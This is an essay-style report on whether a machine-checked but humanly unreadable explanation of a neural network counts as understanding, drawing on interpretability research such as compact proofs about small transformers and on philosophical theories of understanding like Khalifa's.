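# Whether Understanding a Neural Network Requires That a Human Can Follow the Explanation

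## The question and the background it needs

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples, and the people who train one usually cannot say how it does the task. Interpretability researchers try to find out. Most of them picture success as a person reading and following an explanation. But a computer could instead search for an explanation of the network's behaviour, write it in a formal language and pass it to a second program that verifies every step. People could trust this machine-checked explanation without reading it. They might not even be able to read it, because it could run to billions of steps or rely on concepts that no human has. The question is whether anyone would then understand the network.

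The engineers who store the file know that a correct explanation exists, and with suitable software they might use it to make accurate predictions, but they could not say why the network does what it does. The checking program has gone through every step, but it would take an argument to show that this amounts to understanding. A third answer is that nobody understands the network and nothing important is missing. To choose between these answers, it helps to distinguish explanation from understanding-why. An explanation is an account of why or how something happens, and it can be correct whether or not anyone follows it. Someone has understanding-why when they understand why a particular thing happens, rather than merely knowing that it happens. In this report, an unreadable account is a correct, machine-checked explanation that no person can follow. The question is whether such an account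 can give anyone understanding-why, and what we lack if it cannot.

### Weights, activations and features

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a fixed number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. For example, a neuron might have two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and a function that turns negative totals into zero. Inputs of 3 and 4 give 6 − 4 = 2, so the activation is 2. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 2 − 4 = −2, so the activation is 0. After training, the weights stay the same, while the activations depend on the input. Large language models add other operations, but these are also explicit arithmetic.

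A training procedure, rather than a person, sets a neural network's weights. It adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers from many laboratories and universities, points out that developers therefore design the training but not the mechanisms it produces.

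A researcher can have complete access to a neural network and still not know how it does its task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the interpretability researcher to a physicist who has perfect knowledge of the fundamental particles and can move each atom at will. The researcher can read every weight exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and alter any activation midway through a computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi locate the gap in the researcher's knowledge using three levels of description that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982. Consider a small network trained on modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 gives 2. The computational level describes what the network does, which is add numbers in this way. The implementation level describes its weights and multiplications.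 The gap is at the algorithmic level, between these two, which describes the method by which the multiplications achieve the addition. Researchers who analyzed such a network found that it turns the numbers into rotations around a circle and combines the rotations. No one had programmed this method into the network, and it could not have been found just by reading a list of the weights.

*Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022), a review of the philosophical literature on interpretability, gives two reasons why it is hard to understand a network by working upwards from its arithmetic. The first is that so many neurons interact, in such complicated ways, that scientists cannot easily match the activity to anything they recognise in the data. The second is that there are too many steps. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a computation opaque when it contains more relevant steps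 than a human could follow in reasonable time, and nearly every useful network is opaque in that sense. Either unfamiliar concepts or length could make an explanation unreadable.

Researchers try to get past both by looking for features. A feature is a pattern in a network's internal activity that stands for some property of the input and affects the output. The property might be a vertical edge in a picture or positive sentiment in a sentence. Researchers also use the word for the property itself, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a fairly demanding test for when a pattern stands for a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, and the network must use that information, so that removing the pattern makes performance worse. The pattern must also be capable of being wrong,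 which means an experimenter should be able to insert it and make the network treat an input as having a property it lacks.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by finding features of this kind and the causal steps that connect them. The explanations must be faithful, meaning that their steps match what the network computes and don't just produce the same outputs. For example, a pocket calculator agrees with the clock-arithmetic network on every sum, if one takes remainders, but describing how the calculator works doesn't explain the network's rotations.

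Researchers disagree sharply about how far the search has got. The best-known obstacle was a neuron in an early image-recognition network, InceptionV1, that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks spread each feature over many neurons, so that the single neuron is the wrong thing to study. Nick Cammarata, who helped to find some of the original evidence, now thinks that he and others misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons can be understood as they are, even in models with trillions of weights. From preliminary audits of one language model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron responses have one main job and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. Reactions were mixed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised coverage in MIT Technology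 Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

The figures of ninety per cent and a hundredth of one per cent need not contradict each other, because they can measure different things. The first is the share of neurons with a recognisable job, and the second is the share of the whole computation that anyone can account for. Knowing what every part responds to does not fully explain how the parts together produce an answer. If Cammarata is right, fewer explanations will be unreadable because of their concepts, but their length will be as much of a problem as before.

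### What interpretability researchers are aiming at

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as understanding a neural network, and the definitions they use differ on whether an explanation that humans cannot follow would qualify.

Older definitions of interpretability mention humans explicitly. Beisbart and Räz quote one on which a system is interpretable if a human can understand its operations, and another on which the goal is to describe a system's internals "in a way that is understandable to humans". Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be both accurate and understandable to humans, because they hold that the best explanation depends on what concepts the person asking already has and what that person wants to do with the answer. For example, someone who wants a guarantee of safety needs more precision than someone who wants to make a crude adjustment. By this standard,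 an account that no human can follow could be perfectly faithful to the network and still not be a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope this situation will not arise, and their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that humans can understand what successful networks learn.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach practical goals, such as controlling it. This definition seems more open to explanations that no human can follow, but it doesn't settle whether they count. Suppose an engineer types a query into a program, which consults a billion-step explanation of the network and returns a correct prediction. The engineer can predict the network's behaviour, but the definition also requires knowledge of its mechanisms, and it is much less clear that the engineer has that.

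The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, does not require that a human be able to follow the explanation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) has a section titled "A non-human understanding", which describes explanations written in a formal language. These may be as large as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to a person. An algorithm would use them to estimate facts about the network's outputs, such as how often they would be catastrophic, and the goal is to do this more accurately than one could by running the network on random inputs. The explanations are heuristic, so they support estimates rather than guarantees, unlike the compact proofs that other researchers write about small networks. ARC contrasts its goal of "full, algorithmic understanding" with the partial, human understanding that it thinks almost everyone else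 is pursuing.

ARC restated its plan in 2026, when Paul Christiano returned as its executive director. In *returning to arc*, he describes a current language model as a "giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic". People can run it on mathematics problems and count how many it solves, but nobody can work out that rate from the mechanism. He wants to find explanations good enough to predict how a model will behave in new circumstances, and then to use the predictions in training. The plan depends on two claims. Christiano thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that researchers can find such explanations for neural networks using an acceptable amount of resources. His evidence for the first claim is that surprising results in mathematics and physics have nearly always made sense in the end. This is decent evidence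 that explanations exist, but weaker evidence that an explanation found and read by machines would count as understanding, since in nearly all of those historical cases some person did come to follow the reasoning.

People who want humans to understand neural networks disagree about how much a human should understand. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, giving a personal view, defends the aim of fully understanding how networks work. The researcher concedes that "full understanding" has no watertight definition and proposes measuring progress instead. One test is to describe in words when a feature should be active, replace the real activations with those the description predicts, and see whether the model performs as well as before. The researcher reports that, in models trained to have few connections, a person can often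 fully understand the mechanism behind a simple behaviour in a day.

A serious objection, from a commenter on the essay, is that AI systems inherit much of the world's detail, and no human mind can hold it all. Requiring only that a person could answer any particular question, given enough time, doesn't solve the problem. To be sure of the answer, that person would have to rule out some hidden structure elsewhere in the network that overturns it, which again requires the whole network. If this is right, no human can fully understand a large model, even when every part is legible. The objection has less force against someone content with a well-supported answer, though the commenter notes that it is then unclear what remains of the ambition.

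Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to understand models fully. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team was turning from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems of direct practical use. Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now prioritizes work likely to help safety immediately or within about 18 months, and descriptions of models at other levels of abstraction. The reasons are largely practical. Models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down, and investigators need to know why a model recently misbehaved. Neither team's change of priorities commits it to a position on whether an explanation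 nobody can read would count as understanding.

### Understanding in the philosophy of science

Philosophers of science have argued over a closely related question since the 1960s, when Carl Hempel was the leading theorist of explanation. Hempel thought understanding was a distraction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021), he took the word to refer to a psychological effect, a sense of familiarity or of puzzlement relieved. Bad explanations, such as conspiracy theories, can produce that effect as easily as good ones, so it doesn't measure an explanation's worth. For Hempel, a scientific explanation needs a clear logical bearing on experience and must be objectively testable. On this view, an explanation doesn't lose scientific value because no human can follow it.

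Michael Friedman replied in 1974 that Hempel was too quick to infer that understanding is subjective because it is psychological. Knowledge is also partly psychological, since knowing something requires believing it, yet few conclude that knowledge is subjective. Understanding could likewise be a state of mind that has to meet objective standards. Jaegwon Kim added that we want explanations because we want to understand, so a theory of explanation that omits understanding leaves out the purpose of explanation.

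Henk de Regt later cleared up much of this by distinguishing the feeling of understanding, the "aha", from genuine understanding. He argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine understanding. In interpretability, for example, a saliency map highlights the parts of an image to which a network's answer was most sensitive. It can satisfy a viewer without showing how the network works, and Beisbart and Räz cite the worry that after-the-fact explanations of this general type often mislead. Hempel was right to distrust the feeling, but given de Regt's distinction, his argument doesn't show that understanding itself is dispensable. Beisbart and Räz report that many philosophers of science have given up his view of understanding as a mere by-product. An unreadable account will presumably give nobody an "aha". Whether it can give genuine understanding, which matters more,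 depends on what genuine understanding is.

A further distinction, from John Greco, is between the object of understanding, which is the thing understood, and its vehicle, which is the representation through which someone understands it. A map of Midtown Manhattan is a vehicle, and the layout of the streets is the object. People usually think about the object rather than the vehicle. A driver who glances at the fuel gauge forms a belief about the petrol in the tank, and has little reason to think about the gauge itself unless it is faulty. Some philosophers say the object of understanding is the logical relations among a person's own beliefs, and others say it is relations in the world, such as one event's causing another. The second view is the natural one for a neural network, where the object is what goes on inside the network and the explanation is a vehicle.

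On this view, an explanation can be accurate even if no person can read it. If a checking program marks such an explanation "verified", an engineer learns that it is correct but not what it says. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who also call explanations vehicles, state the common philosophical view that someone understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. Grasp is the relation a mind must have to a correct explanation to gain understanding from it, and the explanation's accuracy alone does not provide that relation.

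### Three questions in one

The original puzzle contains three questions, and a person can consistently say yes to one and no to the next.

Whether understanding a network requires someone who understands it depends on what "understanding" means. People speak of "our understanding" of a disease as if it were stored in the journals, and in that sense a correct explanation saved on a disk might already be an understanding of the network. But if understanding why a network behaves as it does is a state of a mind, the disk holds at most the information someone would need to reach that state.

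One could accept that understanding requires someone who understands and still hold that this could be a machine. ARC's algorithm would read the explanation and use it to answer questions about the network, which is a good part of what we expect from a person who understands.

Must a human follow the full explanation, or is a simplified version enough? A map of Midtown leaves out nearly everything in Midtown, but its reader can still understand the street plan. A short summary of an explanation too long to read might work in the same way. However, the mapmakers knew what they were leaving out. Someone who reads only the summary of a billion-step explanation has to trust that the omitted steps contain nothing that would change it, because they cannot read those steps to check.

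## Correct and machine-checked accounts of a network

### Whether every network already has an explanation

Some philosophers think correct explanations of neural networks are easy to find. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that four standard models of scientific explanation apply to networks just as they apply to anything else. Their example is a network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. The network agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time when a hospital used it.

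The simplest of the four is Hempel's deductive-nomological model, in which one explains an event by deducing it from particular facts and at least one law. To explain why the network labelled a mammogram "dense", one lists every weight and connection, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable category. The label then follows by arithmetic. Hempel's statistical model would explain the network's high accuracy by citing its training procedure and data. The other two models are causal and would describe the units and the signals between them.

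An explanation of this kind is enormous, but Erasmus and colleagues argue that its size doesn't matter. A valid deduction remains valid when true premises are added, and a mechanism with a million parts is still a mechanism. A complex explanation may be unsatisfying, and people may be unable to understand it, but it is still an explanation. They accept that, on this view, a great many useless accounts count as explanations.

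Páez replies in *Axe the X in XAI* (XAI is short for "explainable AI") that the thesis is "either trivial or false". It is trivial if an explanation is whatever produced the output, whether or not anyone has described it, because something produced every output. Erasmus and colleagues instead mean explanations that people write down. Páez thinks the thesis is false on that reading, though some of his reasons are stronger than others.

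Páez objects that nobody can verify the weights, because many different settings would fit the training data equally well. This seems mistaken for anyone who has the file of weights, since it specifies one set even though the training data may not. Páez also objects that signals in a network are numbers rather than physical processes, so causal talk about them is only an analogy. That counts against the two causal models that Erasmus and colleagues chose, but it doesn't rule out causal explanation in general. Páez suggests that an account based on what would happen if things were different would suit networks better.

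His best objection is that a list of a network's weights doesn't count as a law. Hempel required laws to be general and explicitly excluded any finite list of statements about particular things, however long. Erasmus and colleagues could try treating the weights as particular facts and the rules of arithmetic as the laws, but those rules are the same for every network, so the list of weights would still contain all the information about this one.

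If Erasmus and colleagues are right, anyone who downloads a network's weights already has a correct explanation of each of its outputs. Almost nobody would say that this person understands the network, so understanding must require more than having a correct explanation. Erasmus and colleagues agree, and they think the additional requirement depends partly on the person, since an explanation that an engineer can understand may make no sense to a radiologist. If Páez is right, the list of weights itself lacks something needed for understanding, whoever reads it. Several correct accounts of the same network, differing in how much they reveal about how it works, would help show how much understanding depends on the account and how much on the reader.

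### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) produced such a collection in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They studied very small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Each network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. They trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. On average, the networks gave the right answer on 99.92% of all inputs.

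They then worked out how one of the networks does this and confirmed that the others do it the same way. A transformer's attention heads give each item in the input a share of influence over the output. In these networks, a number's share grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one. If the input is 12, 40, 41 and 7, the 41 gets about 3.4 times the share of the 40, while the 12 and the 7 get almost nothing. The head copies each number towards the output in proportion to its share, so the network outputs 41. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this only matters when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of inputs.

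Gross and colleagues set out to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy, for example that it answers at least 95% of inputs correctly. Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that computes a number from the network's weights. The second is a theorem that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular network then proves the bound for that network, and the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

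The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs and counts the right answers. It gives the exact accuracy and uses no knowledge of how the network works. The opposite extreme is a proof that the accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no work but is worthless because it holds for every network. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies: brute force, a much shorter "cubic" proof, and 100 variants of a "sub-cubic" proof that is shorter still. The names describe how the work grows with the range of numbers allowed. If the range doubles, a cubic proof takes about eight times as long.

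The cubic proof relies on the fact that the network gets its answer by attending mostly to one number. For the input 5, 41, 12, 30, the proof keeps 41 because it is the largest number, and 30 because the network produces its answer at the last position. It then fills the other places using at most one further value, which gives simpler inputs such as 5, 41, 5, 30 and 12, 41, 12, 30. A mixture of 5s and 12s can't interfere with the answer more than the worse of the two would alone, so if the network is right on all the simpler inputs, it must be right on the original one. Each simpler input covers many original inputs, and the proof saves further work by assuming the worst possible order rather than trying every order.

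The sub-cubic proofs use the whole description of the mechanism. For example, many treat the attention a number receives as depending only on its size. These proofs also group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for the group. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | What it uses about the network | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
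| Brute force | Nothing | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The answer comes from attending to one number, and order hardly matters | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | The full description of the mechanism | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without a trick for adding up errors more tightly | The same description, used less cleverly | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee is lower for shorter proofs because they check less, and a proof has to use the worst case for anything it doesn't check.

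Brute force is practical for four numbers, where Gross has said it takes a minute or so, but it becomes infeasible as the input grows. For networks that find the largest of twenty numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that it would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The cubic proof still guarantees 88.4% accuracy for those networks and takes under two minutes.

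Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs seem both to require and to provide an understanding of the mechanism. They measure the understanding in a proof by counting the quantities it has to look up case by case because it doesn't explain the structure behind them. The brute-force proof has about a billion of these, the cubic proof about 16,000, and the shorter proofs between 4,000 and 8,000. In general, proofs with fewer such quantities are shorter.

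This correlation is partly built in, since a proof with less to look up needs fewer steps. Comparing proofs of the same length is more informative. Some of the short proofs assume that attention depends only on a number's size, which is closer to true for some of the 151 networks than for others. The bound tended to be tighter for networks that fit the assumption better. Gross and colleagues also could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, and they suspect this is partly because they don't fully understand how the network copies.

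The evidence that short proofs provide understanding is weaker. In one case, the researchers replaced a whole table of values with its average and the proof worked almost as well, which showed them that those values hardly vary with the last number in the input. But they concede that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. They also measure understanding by the amount of structure that the proof exploits. This is a property of the proof, much like the quantities in proposals to measure explanations in bits, and a program could exploit that structure without any person knowing about it.

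### Structureless noise

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The description of the mechanism is very nearly right, but the network also contains many small numbers that don't seem to do anything. In the part of the network that sets attention, the pattern "larger numbers get more" has a strength of about 7,800 on their scale, and the next strongest pattern has a strength of about 13. Everything other than the main pattern looks negligible, but this is hard to prove without a long calculation.

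The attention scores come from multiplying several tables of numbers together, and each table contains some noise. Multiplying the tables out shows that the noise stays small, but this takes too long for the shortest proofs. The alternative is to measure the noise in each table separately and assume that it combines in the worst possible way. If a hundred errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their sum will usually be about 10 in size, but a proof that doesn't check the signs has to allow for the worst case, which is 100. In the actual networks, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. The problem would be worse in a deeper network, because the errors can grow at each layer.

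Gross and colleagues speculate that these errors often just happen not to build up, with no short, readable reason why. If so, for some truths about a network, there is nothing to understand beyond the calculation that confirms them.

Somebody may not need to know such truths to understand the network. In a 2025 interview with Filan, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross compares the problem to explaining how a person grows. An ordinary explanation describes the processes of growth. A proof would also have to show that nothing in the body acts like any of the poisons that could kill the person. We don't usually think a biologist needs the second part to understand growth. But when we ask whether a network will ever do something dangerous, we are worried about the equivalent of a hidden poison.

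There are ways to deal with the noise, but each has a drawback. Checking a random sample of the small numbers, or using heuristic estimates of the kind ARC is developing, would give less than certainty. Retraining the network to suppress the noise, as projects that Gross was advising in 2025 tried to do, would produce a proof about a slightly different network.

### Using proofs to judge between explanations

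A proof can also show that an attractive explanation is incomplete. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied small networks that learn to combine rearrangements. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another is always equivalent to a single rearrangement. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the combined one, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

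Two earlier teams had examined networks of this kind and disagreed about how they work. One team said that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. The other said that each neuron tests whether the answer belongs to a certain family, such as the rearrangements that move the second object to the fourth place, and that the network combines the results.

Wu and colleagues found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but missed how the neurons work together. In Wu and colleagues' explanation, the network learns a small set of points that the rearrangements shuffle among themselves. In the main case, these are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space. Because of this symmetry, an idealised version of the network treats every input in essentially the same way, so a single run is enough to check all 14,400 inputs.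 The rest of the proof bounds the difference between the idealised network and the real one.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and tried to turn both the second team's explanation and their own into proofs of the networks' accuracy. The earlier explanation could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. The new one guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them, with a proof that ran about three times as fast as brute force, but it guaranteed nothing for roughly half. When Wu and colleagues looked inside the networks in that half, they found that many departed from the explanation in specific ways, such as leaving out some of the neurons it required. All 100 networks fitted the earlier teams' descriptions, and only the failed proofs showed that some were different.

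More common tests might have missed this. The second team had supported its explanation with experiments that altered the network's activations and observed the effect on performance. Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on a network that the explanation could not fit, and the results still seemed to support it. This gives some reason for the proposal in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) to use compact proofs as a general method of testing an explanation's accuracy and simplicity, however researchers arrived at it.

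The test is much better at confirming explanations than at refuting them. A short proof with a tight bound is strong evidence that the explanation behind it is right. A worthless bound might only mean that part of the proof was too pessimistic, and as Wu and colleagues note, turning an informal explanation into a proof always involves some judgement. For example, the family-testing explanation scored 0% although it contains real information about the neurons.

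The clock-arithmetic network is another case where an attempted proof exposed a gap. Researchers knew that the network uses rotations, but they had left one step as a black box. A later team found that this step approximates the area under a curve by adding up boxes. Gross told Filan that the resulting bounds are still rather loose, because nobody can explain why the network's boxes approximate the area as well as they do. In his experience, whenever he gets stuck shortening a proof, there is something about the network he hasn't understood.

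These examples also show that a compact proof explains both how the method gets the right answer and how the particular network carries it out. The first explanation is short and often elegant. The second consists of tedious bounds on errors and, according to Gross, makes up essentially all of the proof.

### Larger networks

All of these networks are tiny, and Gross doubted in 2025 that compact proofs would work for the large models that companies deploy. Apart from trivial savings, such as treating two capitalisations of the same word as one case, he expected the guarantees to become worthless before the proofs became short. He saw no fundamental obstacle if developers were willing to change a model to make proofs about it easier. This would take considerable effort, but it might be worth it where the stakes are very high.

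One project that Gross was advising used crosscoders, which are second networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations, across all its layers, as a combination of a few features from a large set. If the features didn't affect one another, a proof could deal with them one at a time, without running the model on every piece of text. But they do interact, so the proof has to consider at least every pair. Gross expected the resulting guarantees to be worthless as they stood, and he could not say whether the method would take less computation than brute force. He hoped instead to learn which interactions weaken the proof most, because that is where researchers understand the model least.

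These doubts concern what people can do with explanations they find themselves. Gross also discussed training an AI system to search for compact proofs and using a proof checker to confirm the results. The search could take any amount of time and computation, because only the time needed to check a proof counts towards its length.

### What a checker establishes

If a checker accepts the cubic proof for one of the small networks, it has established that the network, with its current weights, picks the largest number at least about 95% of the time when all 16.8 million inputs are equally likely. This result is narrow, but it is much stronger than a good score on a sample of inputs, because undiscovered errors cannot bring the network's accuracy below the proven bound.

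The guarantee doesn't cover other networks, even ones that the same procedure produced, or inputs outside the set. If some inputs are more common than others in practice, someone has to redo the sum with different weights on the cases, and the guarantee may be weaker. The theorems are also about exact numbers, whereas computers round them, and Gross and colleagues left that difference for later work. They proved the general theorems with pen and paper, so their proofs are not machine-checked from beginning to end. A proof assistant, a program that verifies mathematical arguments line by line, could check those theorems too.

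A checker's approval is also weak evidence that an explanation is right. The brute-force proof passes, although it contains no description of the mechanism. Wu and colleagues designed their checking program so that it does not assume the proposed explanation is correct. Given a false explanation, it still returns a valid but loose bound. The evidence for an explanation is therefore how tight the bound is and how short the proof is.

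A proof checker also cannot determine whether the property was the right one to prove. A network with guaranteed 95% accuracy can still be wrong on 5% of inputs, and these could be the ones that matter most. Someone has to decide which property would make the network safe or useful and express it in a formal language without changing its meaning.

### Three accounts

The theories of understanding in the following sections have different implications for different kinds of correct account, so this section describes three kinds. In all three, a checker has verified everything, including the general theorems.

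**Account A** is the brute-force proof for the network that finds the largest of four numbers. It is perfectly faithful because it consists of the network's own computation on every input. The kind of explanation that Erasmus and colleagues describe, written out for all 16.8 million outputs, would be the same account. Nobody would read it to the end, but a patient person could follow any line. Reading more lines would never reveal why the network keeps getting the answer right, which is the lack of generality that Páez complains of.

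**Account B** is the cubic proof for the same network, together with the description of the mechanism. A researcher can read the argument in an afternoon and see why the network favours larger numbers, why it copies the one it favours, and why a few simpler inputs can stand in for all the rest. The researcher knows what each group of the 34 million arithmetic operations is for without reading the operations themselves. Account B guarantees less than account A (95.3% against 99.92%), but a researcher can learn far more from it about how the network works. It is more general than a list of cases, but it covers only one network and is not a law in Hempel's sense.

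**Account C** is an imagined compact proof about a large network, such as a leading language model. An AI system found it, and a checker has accepted it. Like account B, it is far shorter than a brute-force proof because it exploits how the network works. Unlike account B, it is unreadable, even in its main argument.

"Compact" only means short compared with brute force. The cubic proof for twenty numbers is compact but still contains about half a billion operations. People can follow it because a short argument organises those operations. Account C might have no such argument. A language model may depend on millions of separate facts and rules of thumb, and the proof would have to cover each of them as well as all the bounds on noise. Every step in this version of account C uses ideas that people already have, so anyone could follow any page, and a large team could divide up the whole proof,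 but no one person could keep all of it in mind.

People might also be unable to follow a proof because its concepts are unfamiliar. The proof might be only twenty pages long but refer throughout to a property of text that the model tracks and nobody has a word for. More time and more readers would not help, because even the first page would be baffling.

Filan worried that he might read a machine's proof and feel no wiser. Gross replied that the proof would at least show that an explanation exists, leaving only the gap between "the language of math and the language of your brain". He was optimistic about closing that gap if the proof was short enough. His optimism is reasonable if length is the main problem, but shortening a proof doesn't give readers a concept they lack.

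But an unfamiliar concept does not always make an account unreadable. The sets of points that Wu and colleagues found in their networks had no name before then, and two teams of specialists had looked at the same kind of network without noticing them. A mathematician can now learn the idea from a page of definitions. Account C would be unreadable because of its concepts only if at least one of them were alien, meaning that people could not learn it even with help.

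## Understanding as knowledge of an explanation

For most of the history of philosophy, the usual view was that understanding why something happens is knowing an explanation of it. On this view, knowing a correct explanation of the sky's colour is all it takes to understand why the sky is blue. Philosophers began to attack this "received view" around the start of this century. In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017), Kareem Khalifa argues that it needs revising but is basically right.

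According to the received view, which Höhl quotes in *Scientific Understanding* (2024), a person understands why p if there is some q such that the person knows that q explains why p. Here p is what needs explaining, such as a network's accuracy, and q is the explanation. If this view is correct, an unreadable account can give someone understanding-why only if that person knows the explanation in it.

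Khalifa limits his account to empirical matters and makes no claims about understanding in mathematics. Proofs about networks are mathematics, but a network's weights could have turned out differently in training, so it seems fair to treat its behaviour as an empirical matter.

### Better and worse understanding

Khalifa's main revision is to let understanding come in degrees. In his example, Susan, a leading atmospheric physicist, and Bill, her first-year student, both understand why the sky is blue, but Susan understands it better. A theory of understanding should therefore include both a minimum that everyone who understands must meet and an account of what makes one person's understanding better than another's.

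A person has minimal understanding of why p if they believe that some q explains why p, and this belief is at least approximately true. They don't need to have evidence for it or to have considered alternatives. Ideal understanding, at the other extreme, is understanding that nobody could improve on even in principle. When we say that someone "understands" something, we usually mean that they are close enough to the ideal for the purpose at hand. Khalifa says that he understands why his car moves well enough to drive it, because he knows what the accelerator does, but not well enough to repair it.

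Khalifa calls the set of all correct explanations of p, together with the relations between them, p's explanatory nexus. The nexus for the blue sky includes the short wavelength of blue light, how air molecules scatter it, the mixture of colours in sunlight and how the eye works. Other things being equal, the more completely someone grasps the nexus, the better they understand p. Completeness depends on how many explanations and relations the person grasps, how important these are, and in how much detail the person grasps them, though Khalifa doesn't try to turn this into a score.

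The relations matter because two people can know the same causes and disagree about how they fit together. One cause might work only through another, or both might result from a third. In the small networks that Gross and colleagues studied, larger numbers get more attention, and each network copies the number that gets the most. The two facts explain a network's accuracy only together, and the training procedure explains both. A reader of account B knows the two facts and how they are connected, so on Khalifa's view this reader understands the network fairly well.

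Account A is harder to assess. For q to be a correct explanation of p, Khalifa requires that p be approximately true and that q make a difference to p. For instance, if blue light had a longer wavelength, the sky would be a different colour. He also requires that q meet reasonable standards about what exists and any further standards of the particular science. The arithmetic of a single run seems to make a difference to the output, since the network would have given another answer if its weights had been sufficiently different. Someone who worked through that run would know an explanation of that output. But the 16.8 million runs together don't explain why the network is so accurate. They are the successes and failures that make up its accuracy, so listing them only restates in detail what needed explaining.

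Someone could dispute this verdict, because Khalifa leaves much of the theory of explanation to his readers. Petri Ylikoski (2019), reviewing *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, complains that Khalifa says too little about explanation and even less about the relations between explanations, and that this makes his theory of understanding thin. The complaint is fair here, because Erasmus and colleagues and Páez disagree about whether a list of weights and multiplications explains anything, and Khalifa's conditions don't settle the disagreement.

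### Choosing among rival explanations

Understanding also improves as a person's grasp of the nexus becomes more like scientific knowledge. According to Höhl, Khalifa thinks scientists gain this knowledge by considering several plausible explanations, comparing them using good methods and evidence, and forming their beliefs according to the result. A belief counts as scientific knowledge if this process makes it safe, meaning it could not easily have been false.

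A person's grasp of an explanation is closer to scientific knowledge if they have considered and compared more of its plausible rivals, used better methods to do so, and formed safer and more accurate beliefs as a result. It is also closer if they can use those beliefs for a wider range of scientific purposes. Wu and colleagues did well by these standards when they tested their explanation of the rearrangement networks against an earlier team's. Someone who had merely read and believed their explanation would understand the networks less well than they did, even if both could describe the mechanism equally fully.

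The two ways of improving can conflict. One person might know much more about a network than another but have weaker evidence. Each of Khalifa's principles compares people who are otherwise equal, so there may be no answer as to which of the two understands the network better, or the answer may depend on what they need the understanding for.

### Whether understanding takes a special ability

Many of Khalifa's opponents think that understanding requires both knowledge and abilities, such as the ability to work out what would happen if a cause were different. Khalifa agrees that abilities matter but denies that they are special to understanding. In *EMU Defended* (2015), he says that they are "nothing over and above" the reliable abilities people use in coming to know a correct explanation. (EMU stands for "explanatory model of understanding", his name for his position at the time.) All knowledge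 takes some ability. Knowing what is in front of you takes eyesight, and knowing an explanation takes the ability to tell correct explanations from incorrect ones, for example by running a controlled experiment. Khalifa thinks that a person who can do this and knows the explanation needs no further faculty to understand.

He was replying to Mark Newman, who argued in *EMU and inference* (2014) that a person can know an explanation without understanding it. Newman imagines telling his four-year-old daughter why planes fly. The shape of the wing makes the air move at different speeds above and below it, so the pressure underneath is greater, and this holds the plane up. She knows what the words mean, she trusts her father, and she can repeat the explanation. But if he asks her how a hang-glider stays up, she can't answer.

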